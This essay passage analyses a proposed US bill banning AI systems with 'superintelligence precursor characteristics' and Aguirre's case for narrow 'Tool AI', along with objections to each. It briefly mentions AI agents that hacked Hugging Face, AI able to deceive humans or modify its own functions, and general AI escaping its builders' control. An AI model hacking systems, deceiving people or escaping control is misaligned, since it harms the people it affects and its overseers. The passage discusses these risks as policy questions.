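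The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and one that concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company.

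This wording covers short tasks chained into a long plan. If a system can automate AI research by performing a thousand brief coding jobs, it has the capacity to automate AI research, however short each job is. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the sponsors' summary also covers a model that becomes much more capable with better software around it, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. The agents that hacked Hugging Face would presumably have shown at least two of the banned traits, although a ban on long-term planning might not have applied to them.

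A more serious problem is that the definition may cover ordinary software. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and a trading system that retrains itself every night arguably modifies its own functions. A court might exclude both because neither trait "could lead to" superintelligence in such a system. But relying on a court to do so is risky when violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and, as Reason points out, criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

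Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw leading models already in use. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

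Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. This may reassure the makers of narrow medical tools, but it does not address the objection about leading models. The sponsors might accept a ban on those models, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But the pause is meant to end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. If the ban on precursor traits remains in force, the same models would apparently still be illegal afterwards.

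The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support it but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. His existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. A shorter law would need to define the term and address the same question of how much help from AI counts as automating research.

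### Building only narrow AI

Some people think developers should stop trying to build general AI. Aguirre argues that narrow systems and other controllable tools could bring most of the benefits people want, including medical and scientific advances. He thinks developers can probably devise a way to score performance on nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and train a narrow system to do it better. Such systems also stay within a predictable scope, so society could manage their risks much as it manages those of other powerful technologies.

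He would enforce the limit partly with caps on computation and partly with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Strict liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while developers of more limited systems would have some legal protection. A developer unsure whether strict liability covers a system could leave out one of the three properties or buy insurance. A vague definition would therefore cause fewer problems than it would in criminal law, though liability is of little use after a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

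Aguirre's preferred "Tool AI" can include a general-purpose model of roughly average human ability, combined with narrow systems and guaranteed control, so it is not always narrow in breadth. His proposal resembles Barak and Edelman's defence of short-term AI, since both would give up some independence or long-range planning before giving up broad knowledge.

The main objection is that somebody else will build general AI, and those who held back will have to face it with weaker tools. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

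Aguirre answers that general AI would take power from whoever built it, so winning the race would not benefit the winner. This will persuade only people who already expect a loss of control. He also argues that countries could verify a cap on computation because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. That seems a better answer, at least for very large training runs, but regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability at the same level. By his own figures, the computation needed to run a model of GPT-4's ability at about the speed of human thought fell roughly tenfold between the original GPT-4 and a later model of comparable performance.

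Critics also think that restricting AI to narrow tools would give up too many benefits. Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said in a statement from ITIF (2026) that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices for families. The loss would depend on which property a law banned. Protein-folding software is very useful despite working in a single domain, but the Navier–Stokes proof presumably came from a model with broad training, even though proving one theorem is about as well-defined as a task can be. A law against breadth might therefore have prevented that result, while a law against long-term goals could have allowed it, because the agents only had to finish the proof.
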